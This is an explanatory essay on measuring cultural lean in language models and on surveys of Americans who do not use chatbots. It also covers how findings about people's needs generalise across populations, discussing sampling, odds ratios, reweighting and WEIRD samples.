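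In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from surveys carried out in many countries, and put them to a model made by Anthropic. Its answers most resembled those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers told the model to answer like someone from a particular country, its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of people who speak the language.

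Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, and the more recent dispute is about whether the method works. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated a well-known study by Tao and colleagues (2024), which had placed five of OpenAI's models on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map and found them clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The map places each country on two axes according to its average answers to ten survey questions, on subjects such as happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, national pride, and whether abortion and homosexuality are ever justifiable. One axis runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal freedom and participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

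Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models, including AceGPT, which its developers had trained further on Arabic text, and four models from Chinese developers. Every model they could place was in the self-expression half of the map, even the Chinese models, which had been trained on a great deal of Chinese text.

The researchers then checked how steady the answers were. They put each question to each model ten times in the same words, and 30 times with small changes to the instructions, which might be neutral, friendly or combative and might ask for the view of "an average person" or "a typical human being". From this they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

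**noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across rewordings) ÷ spread between models**

For example, if a model's answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.5 across repeats and by 1.0 across rewordings, while the average answers of the 12 models vary by 1.2, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.0) ÷ 1.2, or 1.25. When the ratio is above 1, a difference between that model and the others could easily be due to wording. The researchers could calculate the ratio for 117 combinations of model and question, and it was above 1 in 49 of them (42%). A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries.

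This is a serious problem for claims that one model is more Western than another. Yi-6B, a Chinese model, was the noisiest of the 12, with a ratio above 1 on nine questions out of ten. Its average position is therefore weak evidence that it resembles OpenAI's models, even though it almost exactly matched the average that Tao and colleagues had reported for them and was much closer to GPT-4o than GPT-4o-mini was.

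The noise is less of a problem for the finding that models share a lean, because the ratio compares models only with one another, not with countries. If all 12 models gave the same Scandinavian-sounding answer to a question, the spread between them would be close to zero and the ratio could be very large, but they would still clearly share a lean. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western lean is robust but the precise positions are not.

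"Western" may still be too strong a word for some of these models, because half the map is a large area and two of the Chinese models were so far towards the secular end that they fell off the top of the chart. Nguyen and Ahmad also include Arabic among the training languages across which the lean holds, but their results can't support that claim. They could not place the Arabic model AceGPT because it refused to answer the question about national pride under every wording, and sometimes refused others. When they filled in the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer as an illustration, AceGPT landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe.

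Tao and colleagues attributed this lean to training text. Nguyen and Ahmad think its presence in models trained on so much Chinese text is evidence against that explanation, and they attribute the lean more to the survey, a set of ten questions in English. Their own experiment can't show which explanation is right, because they asked every model every question in English. Chinese developers also train on English text, so a Chinese model may have picked up the lean from the same sources as an American one. Naous and colleagues (2024), whom Nguyen and Ahmad cite, tested models without a survey. They swapped Arab and Western names and other cultural details in passages of text and found that models favoured the Western ones even in Arabic, which a survey in English can't explain.

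Even a large lean would not show that models serve Western people's needs better, since a model's answers can match the retired teacher's views and still be wrong about the pension rules. Nguyen and Ahmad also told the models to answer the survey with only a number or a category, and hardly anyone uses a chatbot that way. People in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar use generative AI more than Americans do, which would be surprising if a Western lean made models useless to them, although many residents of both countries come from elsewhere.

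The lean could matter more when someone asks for advice about how to live. A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home might get an answer that focuses on her own plans, when she and everyone she knows would start from what she owes him. The lean would then make the answer less useful to her. But survey scores are a poor way to predict such advice. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether homosexuality is justifiable, 25 of 29 rewordings produced a different number from the first wording, usually a nearby one. To find out how the model would advise the woman, someone has to ask it her question.

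## What did a study of Americans who do not use chatbots find?

People who rarely or never use chatbots are missing from chat logs, so Zhou and colleagues asked Americans in this group what they need. They were much more likely than regular users to count physical work among their most important tasks, a difference too large to put down to chance. They were also somewhat more likely to count caring for others. In interviews they described problems that few benchmarks contain, such as those involving insurance policies or a dentist's booking website. But the study is much weaker evidence that non-adopters need different help from everyone else, or that they want it from a chatbot.

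### How the researchers asked

The researchers first conducted interviews, in the spring of 2024. They emailed people in their own communities, in places such as Delaware, Oklahoma, Georgia and California, and found more participants through referrals. They interviewed 23 people in nine states, aged 19 to 67, by video for 45 to 60 minutes each, and gave each a $30 gift card. Fourteen had never used a chatbot, and all but one of the rest had used one no more than ten times. Nineteen were women. The researchers had contacted 40 women and only 15 men, and far fewer of the men qualified, because they had already used chatbots.

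After difficulties in the pilot sessions, the interviewers began with daily "pain points" rather than chatbots. They asked which tasks were tedious or hard, which subjects people couldn't find good information about, and what they wished someone had explained better. The interviewers then asked how likely each person would be to use a chatbot for any of these problems, and played recordings of ChatGPT doing things like writing a grocery list.

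However, participants knew that the study was about AI. The recruitment email was titled "Broadening Applications of Public Chat Models" and promised a ChatGPT tutorial. People who wanted nothing to do with chatbots would probably have deleted it, and participants may have thought first of problems that a computer could solve.

A year later, the researchers ran a five-minute survey of 136 non-adopters and 94 adopters on Prolific, a site for paid online tasks. Of the non-adopters, 98 used a chatbot every few months and 38 had never used one. The paper defines adopters in one place as people who use chatbots at least a few times a week, and in another as daily users only.

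The survey listed ten kinds of task. Eight came from the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The researchers added caring for others, which had come up in the interviews, and creative tasks, which are common in research on language models. Each person picked the three tasks most important in their work or personal life and the three that caused the most pain.

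### What each group put first

Non-adopters were over four times as likely as adopters to put physical tasks, such as cleaning, cooking and yard work, in their top three. They were 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Adopters more often chose creative tasks, reading and writing, and navigating technology.

The researchers checked each difference with a two-proportion z-test, which compares it with what chance would typically produce:

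**z = (share of one group − share of the other) ÷ typical chance difference between groups of that size**

If the two groups are really alike, z will fall between about −2 and 2 in 95 cases out of 100. For physical tasks it was 6.13. That figure and the sizes of the groups imply that about half the non-adopters chose physical tasks, compared with roughly one adopter in eight. For example, shares of 52% and 13% differ by 39 percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of 6.4 points, and dividing 39 by 6.4 gives a z of about 6.1.

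For caregiving, z was 2.35, which corresponds to shares of around 40% and 25%. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about twice in 100 tries, and the researchers compared ten tasks, so one such result would not be very surprising. But the interviews had already pointed to caregiving, which makes a fluke less likely. The finding is reasonable, but another survey should check it.

Everyone made exactly three choices. If non-adopters choose physical tasks more often than adopters do, they must therefore choose something else less often, even if they care about writing as much as adopters do.

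The groups differed much less when they picked the tasks that caused the most pain. Many tasks showed no significant difference, and Zhou and colleagues single out only one that did: adopters found learning new skills more painful. This weakens the claim that the two groups have different needs, since a person can rank cooking among their most important tasks without needing help with it. The survey also asked how much more assistance people needed with each task, which is a closer measure of need than the other two questions, but the paper reports no results from it.

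The survey also does not show that people avoid chatbots because developers neglect physical work. People's jobs could explain both whether they use chatbots and how important they consider physical tasks. A hotel cleaner, for example, is likely to rate physical tasks as important and has little occasion to use a chatbot during a shift. The researchers compared the two groups without adjusting for occupation, education or sex.

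### What the interviews add

The interviews show the problems much more clearly. People had trouble getting information that fitted their own case, about insurance, immigration and personal finance as well as the pension described earlier. One Black woman wanted to know which diseases are common among African Americans and how to reduce the risk. Another person quit a nursing degree after five years because they were not comfortable with the computer. A third had been looking for a dentist for almost two years and blamed online booking systems that did not work.

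Over half of the 23 participants talked about running a household or doing other unpaid work, much of which was planning. One described scheduling mixed groups of pupils from two grades as "a huge nightmare" and wished a chatbot could take in everyone's timetable and suggest a time. The researchers call this kind of work the mental load, the effort of keeping track of what everyone needs and making sure it happens. Sixteen of the 23 said they had no trouble with calculations or creative tasks, though developers train and test language models heavily on both.

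The interviews can't show that these needs are peculiar to non-adopters, because the researchers interviewed no adopters. People who use ChatGPT every day also have insurance policies. The survey included both groups, and on technology it suggests the opposite. Adopters more often called "technology navigation" important, and the survey's examples of it, uploading tax documents and scheduling appointments online, were much like the problems in the interviews.

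A need that non-adopters share with other people can still deserve a developer's attention. If nearly everyone struggles with insurance and no benchmark tests how well models help with it, developers have even more reason to write one. Zhou and colleagues searched for such tests only in papers published by the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology, so they can't say what companies test in private.

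### Can a chatbot help with physical work?

A chatbot can't give physical help, such as mopping a floor or lifting someone out of a bath. If half the non-adopters in the survey were asking for that kind of help, a better language model would be of little use to them.

Zhou and colleagues reply that physical and domestic work also takes thought. Somebody has to plan meals, work out how to bathe a parent with a bad hip and arrange for the decorator to come when the teacher isn't there. They propose a benchmark task in which a person having surgery in a week needs to change their routines to avoid discomfort and injury. A model would have to gather medical information and adapt it to the person's life. The researchers would judge it partly by whether the person felt in control and understood their situation better.

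The interviews support this reply better than the survey does. Only five of the 23 interviewees brought up routine physical chores, while ten brought up unpaid organising and planning. The survey grouped "cleaning, cooking, yard work" under one heading, so someone who ticked it might have meant deciding what to cook, doing the cooking, or just that dinner is important to them. A follow-up could separate the planning from the physical work and ask which people would hand over.

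Even where a chatbot could help, something else might help more. The person without a dentist may need a receptionist who answers the phone. The former nursing student quit because of the computer, and would have had to use that same computer to ask a chatbot questions.

### What "40% less likely" means in a balanced sample

Zhou and colleagues also found that participants with a professional degree or a doctorate were nearly three times as likely to have adopted chatbots as those without a two-year degree. Rural participants were 40% less likely to have done so than urban ones, and women were 30% less likely than men.

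The directions of the differences are plausible, but the percentages don't describe Americans in general. So few Prolific workers avoid chatbots that the researchers turned adopters away at random to balance the two groups. This lowers the share of adopters in every subgroup and changes how the subgroups compare with one another.

Suppose a site has 1,000 urban and 1,000 rural members, and researchers keep every non-adopter but only one adopter in four. The odds in the last column are adopters divided by non-adopters.

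| Invented example | Adopters | Non-adopters | Share who are adopters | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, urban | 800 | 200 | 80% | 4 |
| Whole site, rural | 600 | 400 | 60% | 1.5 |
| After balancing, urban | 200 | 200 | 50% | 1 |
| After balancing, rural | 150 | 400 | 27% | 0.375 |

On the whole site, 60% of rural members and 80% of urban members are adopters, so rural members are 25% less likely to be adopters. After balancing, they are 45% less likely, although nobody's habits have changed. The odds ratio, which is the rural odds divided by the urban odds, is 0.375 both before balancing (1.5 ÷ 4) and after it (0.375 ÷ 1), because balancing divides both groups' odds by four. This works only if the researchers turn adopters away at random, without favouring city dwellers, for example.

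Odds ratios can also mislead because they often sound more dramatic than the difference in shares. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults and reported that women had 60% lower odds of using chatbots than men, after adjusting for age, income, education and region. In their raw figures, 87% of men and 75% of women used chatbots, so women were about 14% less likely to use them, not 60%.

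Balancing the sample does not bias the comparison of tasks. If the researchers turn away adopters at random, those who remain should choose physical work as often as those turned away.

The bigger problem is that the non-adopters were recruited through Prolific, where people fill in surveys online for money. These people can already manage a web form, so the survey will tend to miss those who have the most trouble with technology. A 70-year-old on Prolific is probably quite unlike most 70-year-olds who avoid chatbots. Prolific matched its recruits to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, but only 18 of the 230 people in the final sample were 65 or older. Adopters and non-adopters in the sample were also of broadly similar ages, which is not true of the country as a whole. A Pew Research Center survey from February 2026 found that 77% of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot, against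 34% of those under 30 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don’t people use chatbots?*).

### Some people can't, and some won't

Researchers were studying people who do without a technology long before chatbots existed. In *They came, they surfed, they went back to the beach*, a conference draft from 1999, Wyatt (2000) objected that policymakers and scholars treated not using the internet as a deficiency to correct. Wyatt separated people who had never used it from people who had stopped, and within each group separated those who didn't want it from those who couldn't get it. The second distinction matters because cheaper access or lessons might help someone who can't get online but wouldn't help someone who tried the internet and found it boring.

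Wyatt cites a U.S. telephone survey from October 1995 that found about as many former internet users as current ones, roughly 8% each. Zhou and colleagues may have a similar group in their sample but be unable to identify it. Some of the 98 non-adopters who use a chatbot every few months may be beginners. Others may have found it unhelpful and mostly stopped using it, which would be useful for a developer to know.

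Satchell and Dourish, in *Beyond The User* (2009), list six forms of non-use. Some people are late to adopt a technology, some actively resist it, some are disenchanted and miss how things were before, and some are not interested. Others are disenfranchised, meaning that something such as money, disability or location shuts them out. In the sixth form, displacement, someone else operates the technology for them, as when one villager owns a telephone and passes on everyone's messages. A retired teacher whose daughter asks ChatGPT the pension question would be in this group. A survey would count the teacher as a non-adopter, but the teacher would still benefit from a better answer.

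Zhou and colleagues know this research and conclude that obstacles, rather than resistance, keep many non-adopters from using chatbots. One interviewee had been waiting for a younger sister to teach them how to use ChatGPT and said, "I wish I knew about it." This shows that some non-adopters are willing to use chatbots, but not how common they are, because everyone interviewed had answered an email about chatbots.

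Gottfried and colleagues give a better idea of the numbers. They asked Americans who never use chatbots about five possible reasons:

| Reason for never using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Worried about personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

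Two-thirds of the non-users in the study said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year, and only 5% thought it very or extremely likely.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The interviews took place in 2024, and American use has grown a great deal since. Many people who were willing to use chatbots have presumably started, which would leave a more reluctant group for Pew to survey. The reasons also overlap. Since 83% cited lack of interest and 55% cited not knowing how, at least 38% must have cited both, and it is hard to be interested in a chatbot when you don't know what it could do for you.

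In a December 2025 survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, people who looked after relatives and did not use technology were more likely to say that they faced no barriers to using it. NORC similarly thinks this may mean they didn't know what was available. That could be right, but a carer who had considered a monitoring app and decided against it would give the same answer.

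Kellner, Massou and Morelli (2010), in *(Re)Examining the Non-Use of ICT*, cite a 2009 survey in which half of the Americans who did not use the internet gave lack of interest as their main reason. They note that such people may still become users later.

The Italian survey tried to separate the two groups directly. Savoldi and colleagues classed 59.5% of its 373 non-users as deliberate, because they preferred not to use chatbots or saw no point in them, and 40.5% as lacking knowledge or skills. Only 32% of the deliberate non-users had no interest in ever using a chatbot. When asked what would change their minds, 70% of those lacking knowledge or skills wanted help with understanding and using chatbots. The participants had volunteered, mostly after seeing the survey online or in the press, and 69% were graduates, compared with about 15% of Italians, so the split among Italian non-users in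 general could be quite different.

People sometimes refuse AI for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) collected ethical objections from scientists who write their own programs and don't use AI tools, most commonly about the environment and the conduct of AI companies. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of personal advice, found that people also refuse chatbots for some purposes and not others. On average, 39% of its LGBTQ+ respondents had asked or would ask a chatbot for advice about relationships, but only 12% would do so about sex. It also describes a participant who would probably still resist AI if it were better designed.

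### What developers owe to people who refuse

Satchell and Dourish warn developers against treating a study of non-adopters as a guide to winning customers. They recall a paper on an early system for tracking people around a workplace, whose designers treated workers' worries about privacy mainly as a threat to the project. An AI company could make the same mistake with the 54% who gave privacy as a major reason for not using chatbots, treating them as reluctant customers and writing a more reassuring privacy page. Taking their worry seriously would mean looking at how much data the company collects and whether it needs to.

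People who refuse a technology are still affected by it. Wyatt had a driving licence and could afford a car but chose not to own one. A close friend took this as a failure to grow up, and other people's cars still slowed Wyatt's bus and polluted the air. Similarly, someone who refuses chatbots is worse off if their clinic replaces its receptionist with one. Baumer, Ames and colleagues, in *Why study technology non-use?* (2015), point out that people may also use a technology against their will. Many who never open a chatbot now read language-model summaries above their search results. Zhou and colleagues left such built-in models out of their study, so it provides little evidence about people who encounter AI this way.

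Zhou and colleagues want non-use to be "a *choice*, rather than an inevitable circumstance". This gives developers a reason to make chatbots easier for people who struggle with them, but not to keep pressing people who have decided against them. For non-use to be a choice, people must also be able to say no without losing much. Developers who sell a chatbot to a clinic, for example, can make it easy for patients to reach a person instead.

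Designers can sometimes also serve people who refuse a technology. Satchell and Dourish describe a plan for a digital screen in an inner-city neighbourhood. Some residents wanted it to show personal, local information, while others disliked the idea and wanted to pass by unnoticed. The designers talked to people who would never use the screen and learned from them what to avoid. They came up with a picture of the city in which the colour of the sky showed air quality. Residents who wanted more could download the data to their phones, and the rest could treat it as a picture.

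### How far the researchers would generalise

Zhou and colleagues say they meant the interviews to map out who non-adopters are, rather than to support claims about all of them. Besides the limits of country, language and internet access mentioned earlier, they note that they did not ask systematically about disability, even though physical needs turned out to be prominent, and that they interviewed nobody who identified as non-binary. They add that people were unlikely to bring up their most sensitive or upsetting needs in a single video call with a stranger. They also warn that the OECD's list of skills rests on a view of work and its value that not everyone shares.

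The researchers would not expect the problems they found to be "the most universally salient". A repeat of the study in Kenya or rural Japan might find that people there rarely mention pensions and dentists' websites, or that they complain about them as much as Americans do.

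## When does a finding about needs hold for people who were not studied?

A finding about needs should hold for other people if the cause of the need is also present in their lives. Americans struggle with health insurance policies partly because they have to choose between so many, so this trouble should be rarer in a country where the state pays for treatment. People probably have trouble understanding official letters almost everywhere. If two populations differ only in their mix of ages, jobs or places, researchers can correct for that with simple arithmetic. This correction doesn't help when the rules and services differ, or when the researchers never reached some of the people.

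### What psychologists found outside the usual samples

Psychologists were debating this question long before chatbots existed. In *The neglected 95%* (2008), Arnett found that study participants in the psychology journals he examined were predominantly American, as were the journals' authors and editors. He pointed out that most of the world's population lives in vastly different conditions from Americans. Henrich and colleagues used his count of participants when they coined the label WEIRD.

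A narrow sample does little harm if people everywhere are much alike, so Henrich and colleagues reviewed studies comparing populations. Some used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, whereas the illusion hardly affected San foragers in the Kalahari. Others used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money with a stranger, who can accept the split or refuse it and leave both with nothing. Americans usually offered close to half, but people in some small-scale societies offered much less.

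Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, replied that such results may show that people interpreted the game differently, rather than that they have deep psychological differences. When a visiting researcher hands someone money to share with a stranger, that person has to guess what kind of situation it is. Wen, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research*, describe a case that fits this explanation. Ju/'hoan people in southern Africa behaved more selfishly in these games because playing anonymously removed the customs that normally govern sharing.

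The main evidence that populations differ little comes from *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018). Researchers repeated 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people, in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the experiments found the original effect again. Effect sizes depended more on the experiment than on who took part, and they differed little between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples.

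This is less reassuring than it sounds, because nearly half of the experiments failed to produce the original result, and an effect that doesn't exist can't vary between countries. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, also doubt that the project could have detected cultural differences. They simulated studies with the same mix of countries, setting in advance how much culture mattered, and applied the project's own test. When a typical effect shrank with cultural distance from the United States until it vanished in the most distant countries, the test found a difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples in only 28% of the simulations. When the effect shrank by half instead of vanishing, the test found a difference in 4%.

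The test was weak because the participants were too similar. Americans made up 39% of them, and the samples came from universities and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used World Values Survey answers to measure each country's cultural distance from the United States. The most distant countries score about 0.3, but 91% of the project's samples scored below 0.15. The average participant's score was 0.062, lower than Germany's 0.069, though that average presumably includes the Americans, who score zero.

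Three of these critics are Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, who have a stake in the idea that populations differ. Their team also reanalysed the project's real data using cultural distance, and the results hardly changed. *Many Labs 2* is therefore reasonable evidence that students and online workers in different countries respond alike to short psychological tasks. It provides little evidence about people who are unlike students, such as the more than 700 million adults who have never been to school.

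### Why needs may vary more

Even if those tasks had produced identical results everywhere, people's needs could still differ a great deal. The researcher sets the conditions in a psychology experiment, but needs arise from people's own circumstances, including prices, the services their government runs and the paperwork involved in using them. Two people with identical minds will need different help if the tax office sends one a completed form to check and the other a blank form to fill in.

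A medicine can work differently from one country to the next, even though its chemistry stays the same. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2026), a set of principles for drug researchers, includes healthcare systems among the things that can change a drug's effectiveness. One of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees had trouble with dentists' booking websites, and that trouble must depend on the healthcare system at least as much as a drug's effectiveness does.

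But some needs may vary less than the psychology does. Everyone falls ill, most people look after someone at some point, and few people like dealing with officials. How widely a need holds also depends on how broadly the researcher describes it. A need described as "choosing between the payout options of an American teachers' pension" will not hold in Kenya. "Making a financial decision that is hard to undo" holds nearly everywhere, but it gives a developer little idea of what to build or test. A description in between, such as "finding out which rules apply to me", may be the most useful, because a developer can test it against each country's rules.

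### Correcting for a different mix of people

*Transporting* (2025), an introduction to the subject for epidemiologists, separates two tasks. The first is applying a result to the wider population from which the sample was drawn, and the second is applying it to a partly or completely different population. Using an online survey of Americans to describe all Americans is the first task, and using it to describe Kenyans is the second. The same calculations can be used for both, but their assumptions are much harder to defend for Kenyans.

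The method is reweighting, which statisticians also call poststratification. The researcher divides people into groups, such as urban and rural, and finds the share of each group in the sample that has the need. The researcher then looks up how large each group is in the target population, usually in a census, and calculates:

**share of the target population with the need = sum, over all groups, of (share of the group with the need × the group's share of the target population)**

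Poststratification, which weights each group's results by its share of the target population, gives the right answer if the sample includes people from every group and members of each group are as likely to have the need in the target population as in the sample. *A causal inference framework for poststratification* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that taking part must not itself change people's answers.

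Suppose a researcher finds that 40% of urban people and 10% of rural people need help with some task. The sample is 80% urban, so the overall share is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%. The researcher wants to estimate the share in another country, where 30% of people live in cities. Reweighting the results to match that country's population gives 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10%, or 19%.

Now suppose that rural people in the second country are three times as likely to have the need as those in the sample, perhaps because the nearest government office is a day's journey away. The true share is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 30%, or 33%.

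| Invented example | Urban people with the need | Rural people with the need | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, 80% urban | 40% | 10% | 34% |
| Second country, 30% urban, by reweighting | 40% | 10% | 19% |
| Second country, in truth | 40% | 30% | 33% |

Reweighting made the estimate worse. The uncorrected figure of 34% was only one point from the truth because two errors cancelled out: the sample had too few rural people, and those it had were less likely to have the need than rural people in the second country. Reweighting corrected only the first error, which left the estimate 14 points off. The researcher could not have detected this from the sample, because it included no rural people from the second country.

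### Working out which differences matter

Researchers can still reason about whether the first condition is likely to hold. Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath (2022), in *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability*, propose doing this with a diagram that lists everything that might influence the outcome and has arrows from causes to effects. Wen and colleagues explain that the researcher then marks where the two populations differ. In their example, a study of how schooling affects intelligence, regions might differ in the age at which children start school.

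For the retired teacher's pension, the diagram might have one arrow from age to needing help, because people choose a payout when they retire, and another from the pension rules to needing help. If two American states have the same rules but one has an older population, the researcher marks age as a difference, and reweighting by age should be enough. If the rules also differ, the researcher has to mark them too, and no mixture of people from the first state can represent people in the second. The researcher then has to ask people in the second state, or at least read its rules.

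The diagram's accuracy depends on how well the researcher knows both places. A team that has never been to rural Kenya may not think to include the day's journey to the government office.

The questions also have to mean the same thing in both populations. Wen and colleagues describe a test of inventiveness in which children must bend a pipe cleaner into a hook to reach a reward. About half of Western children solve it by age seven or eight. Among children aged 4 to 12 in the Congo, only 2% of BaYaka foragers and 14% of Bandongo fisher-farmers solved it. But researchers saw the same children making jewellery and toys from the pipe cleaners outside the test.

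Surveys of needs could go wrong in the same way. A woman who lives with her parents and sisters might say she needs no help "caring for others" because she doesn't think of the care she gives all day as a separate task. A researcher who compared her answer with an American's could mistake a difference in how they understood the phrase for a difference in need.

Choosing the groups for reweighting also takes some judgment. Oh and colleagues advise including only characteristics that affect both who takes part and the outcome, because each one added divides the sample into smaller groups. Six age bands, two sexes, urban or rural residence and four levels of education make 96 groups. If the 136 non-adopters whom Zhou and colleagues surveyed were divided this way, there would be fewer than two people per group on average.

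A statistical model can estimate figures for small groups using data from larger ones. Kennedy and Gelman, in *Know your population and know your model*, recommend this approach for psychology, adapting a method that political scientists use. For example, the model can estimate the figure for older rural men with little schooling from data on older people, rural people, men and people with little schooling. If the data include nobody who fits all four descriptions, the figure is an educated guess.

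### People whom no weight can represent

Oh and colleagues tested reweighting on real data by estimating the share of Koreans aged 40 to 69 who smoked in 2001. They used a health study of 10,030 people who did not come from a random sample. The study had too many people in their sixties, so they weighted each participant by the number of people of that age and sex in the country divided by the number in the study. Each man in his forties counted as 1,651 men.

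Weighting raised the estimated smoking rate from 25.7% to 26.5%. A nationally representative survey from the same year found 29.7%, so weighting closed only a fifth of the gap. Oh and colleagues suggest that something besides age and sex, such as social class, affected both who joined the study and who smoked.

Reweighting can't repair a coverage gap, because a group with no members in the study has no defined weight. If the group has a million members, its weight would be a million divided by zero. Counting other people more heavily would not reveal what the missing group needs.

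The researcher can still work out the possible range for the whole country. Suppose a quarter of the country never goes online, and an online survey finds that 20% of everyone else has some need. The national figure is 15% if nobody offline has the need and 40% if all of them do. Surveying another 10,000 people online would not narrow that range, but surveying 50 randomly chosen offline people would narrow it a great deal. If 15 of the 50 had the need, the national estimate would be 22.5%, give or take about 3 points for sampling error.

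A group can also look well covered when a survey has missed some kinds of people within it. Zhou and colleagues' online survey included few people aged 65 or over. If a researcher weighted their answers to count three times, older people who are comfortable online would have more influence on the results, but older people who avoid computers would still have none.

Sometimes the need being studied keeps people from taking part. Oh and colleagues imagine a study of obesity that every obese person avoids because of their weight. The study would find no obesity, and no weighting could recover the true rate. Online surveys have much the same problem with people who need help using computers.

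### Absent, less common or lower on the list

People who say that a need "doesn't generalise" may mean that it doesn't exist elsewhere, that it is less common there, or that other needs come before it.

It is hard to show that a need is absent, and one person who has it is enough to disprove the claim. Suppose researchers repeated Zhou and colleagues' interviews in another country with 23 people chosen at random, and nobody mentioned insurance. As many as 12% of the population could still have trouble with it, because a sample of 23 would miss a need that common about one time in 20. The true figure could be even higher, since people don't mention every problem in an hour's conversation.

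A claim that a need is less common in one place than another needs surveys in both places that ask about it in the same way. Such a claim compares shares of each population, which can mislead if one population is much larger. For example, 10% of Indians is about as many people as 40% of Americans.

A need can rank lower in one country than in another even if it is equally common in both. Suppose 30% of people in each of two countries need help choosing insurance. In the first country, no other need is as common. In the second, 45% need help reading official letters and 40% need help getting a fair price for their crops, so insurance comes third. If a survey recorded only each person's greatest need, insurance might hardly appear in the second country's results, although the same share of people there need help with it.

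Zhou and colleagues' caution is mostly about how needs rank, so many people elsewhere could still have the problems they found. It doesn't give developers reason to treat pensions and insurance as purely American problems. But even if people in Kenya also have trouble with insurance, that wouldn't show that the American list of needs suits Kenya.

### Saying in advance where a finding should hold

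Researchers could prevent some of this confusion by stating which people they think a finding covers. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, propose that every paper reporting a psychological study include such a statement in its discussion section. They say that few papers identify their target population and even fewer justify treating the sample as representative of it, so readers assume the broadest possible claim. The statement also has to cover situations and materials, because a study samples those as well as people.

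Researchers might say that one finding, that non-adopters more often put physical work among their most important tasks, applies to American adults who take paid surveys online. They might predict the same result on another survey site or with a differently worded list of tasks, and make no prediction about people who are never online. For the finding about trouble with insurance, they might predict that fewer people will mention the problem where a single public insurer covers everyone. Researchers in Canada could check that prediction, which would make it more useful than a general warning that results may differ elsewhere.

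If researchers repeat a study in another country and get a different result, the original team can say that the new version changed too much to count as a replication. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) argues that researchers often can't settle such disputes after the fact, and that stating the limits of a finding in the original paper would remove the ambiguity.

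*It is OK to be a WEIRD science*, an essay on the psychology blog Replication Index, criticises the custom of ending papers with an admission that the sample was WEIRD, because the admission rarely changes how anyone reads the results. Readers still take an American study to be about people in general and an Iranian study to be about Iranians. The essay recommends that papers name the population they studied and limit their claims to it.

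Much of what AI researchers write about the limits of their samples is vague, and it is fair to criticise it. But developers still need to draw conclusions about people outside the sample. A company that offers a chatbot in 150 countries will make some assumption about what people in each of them need, and a careful guess from American evidence may be better than a careless one. Bulbulia (2024) argues that researchers should seek generalisations wherever possible and narrow the target population only when the question calls for it, as when a study of elderly care excludes small children.

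But the same essay gives a good reason not to rely on a single worldwide average. It re-examines 214 estimates of how well mindfulness therapy works, from studies in many countries. The average effect was 0.47, on a scale where 0.5 is moderate, but the true effect in any one study could plausibly lie between −0.10 (slightly harmful) and 1.10 (very large). Most of the strongest results came from Iran and China, so the average overstated the benefit for patients in the West and understated it for patients in those two countries. An average of needs across 50 countries could likewise be accurate and still not help a developer working in one of them.

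### Countries, and the differences within them

The label WEIRD has helped researchers notice whom they leave out, but it is a poor tool for predicting where a finding will hold. The researchers who coined it meant it as a rhetorical device. For *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues turned it into a measurement by scoring each country on the five traits in the acronym, averaging the scores and dividing the countries at the mean. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that this had odd results. It put Chile in the same category as Germany and Sweden, but Costa Rica and Uruguay in the other. It also classed the American University of Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, as "non-rich" despite its gold-plated pillars.

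Even with better scores for each pillar, a single scale from more to less WEIRD would combine factors that matter for different needs. Whether someone needs help comparing insurance policies depends on how their country pays for healthcare, which differs greatly between Canada and the United States, though both are plainly WEIRD. Whether they need help reading a form depends on their schooling and the language of the form. A researcher should compare healthcare systems for the first need and literacy levels for the second, rather than use an overall measure of cultural distance for either.

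People within a country also differ widely. In the Korean health study, 53% of men in their forties smoked, compared with fewer than 4% of women the same age. Young Americans are far more likely than old ones to use ChatGPT, while Microsoft's estimates of AI use for the United States and Poland were nearly identical. In the invented example, urban and rural people in the sample differ by 30 points. If the first condition had held, the two countries would have differed by only 15 points, entirely because a larger share of people live in cities in one of them.

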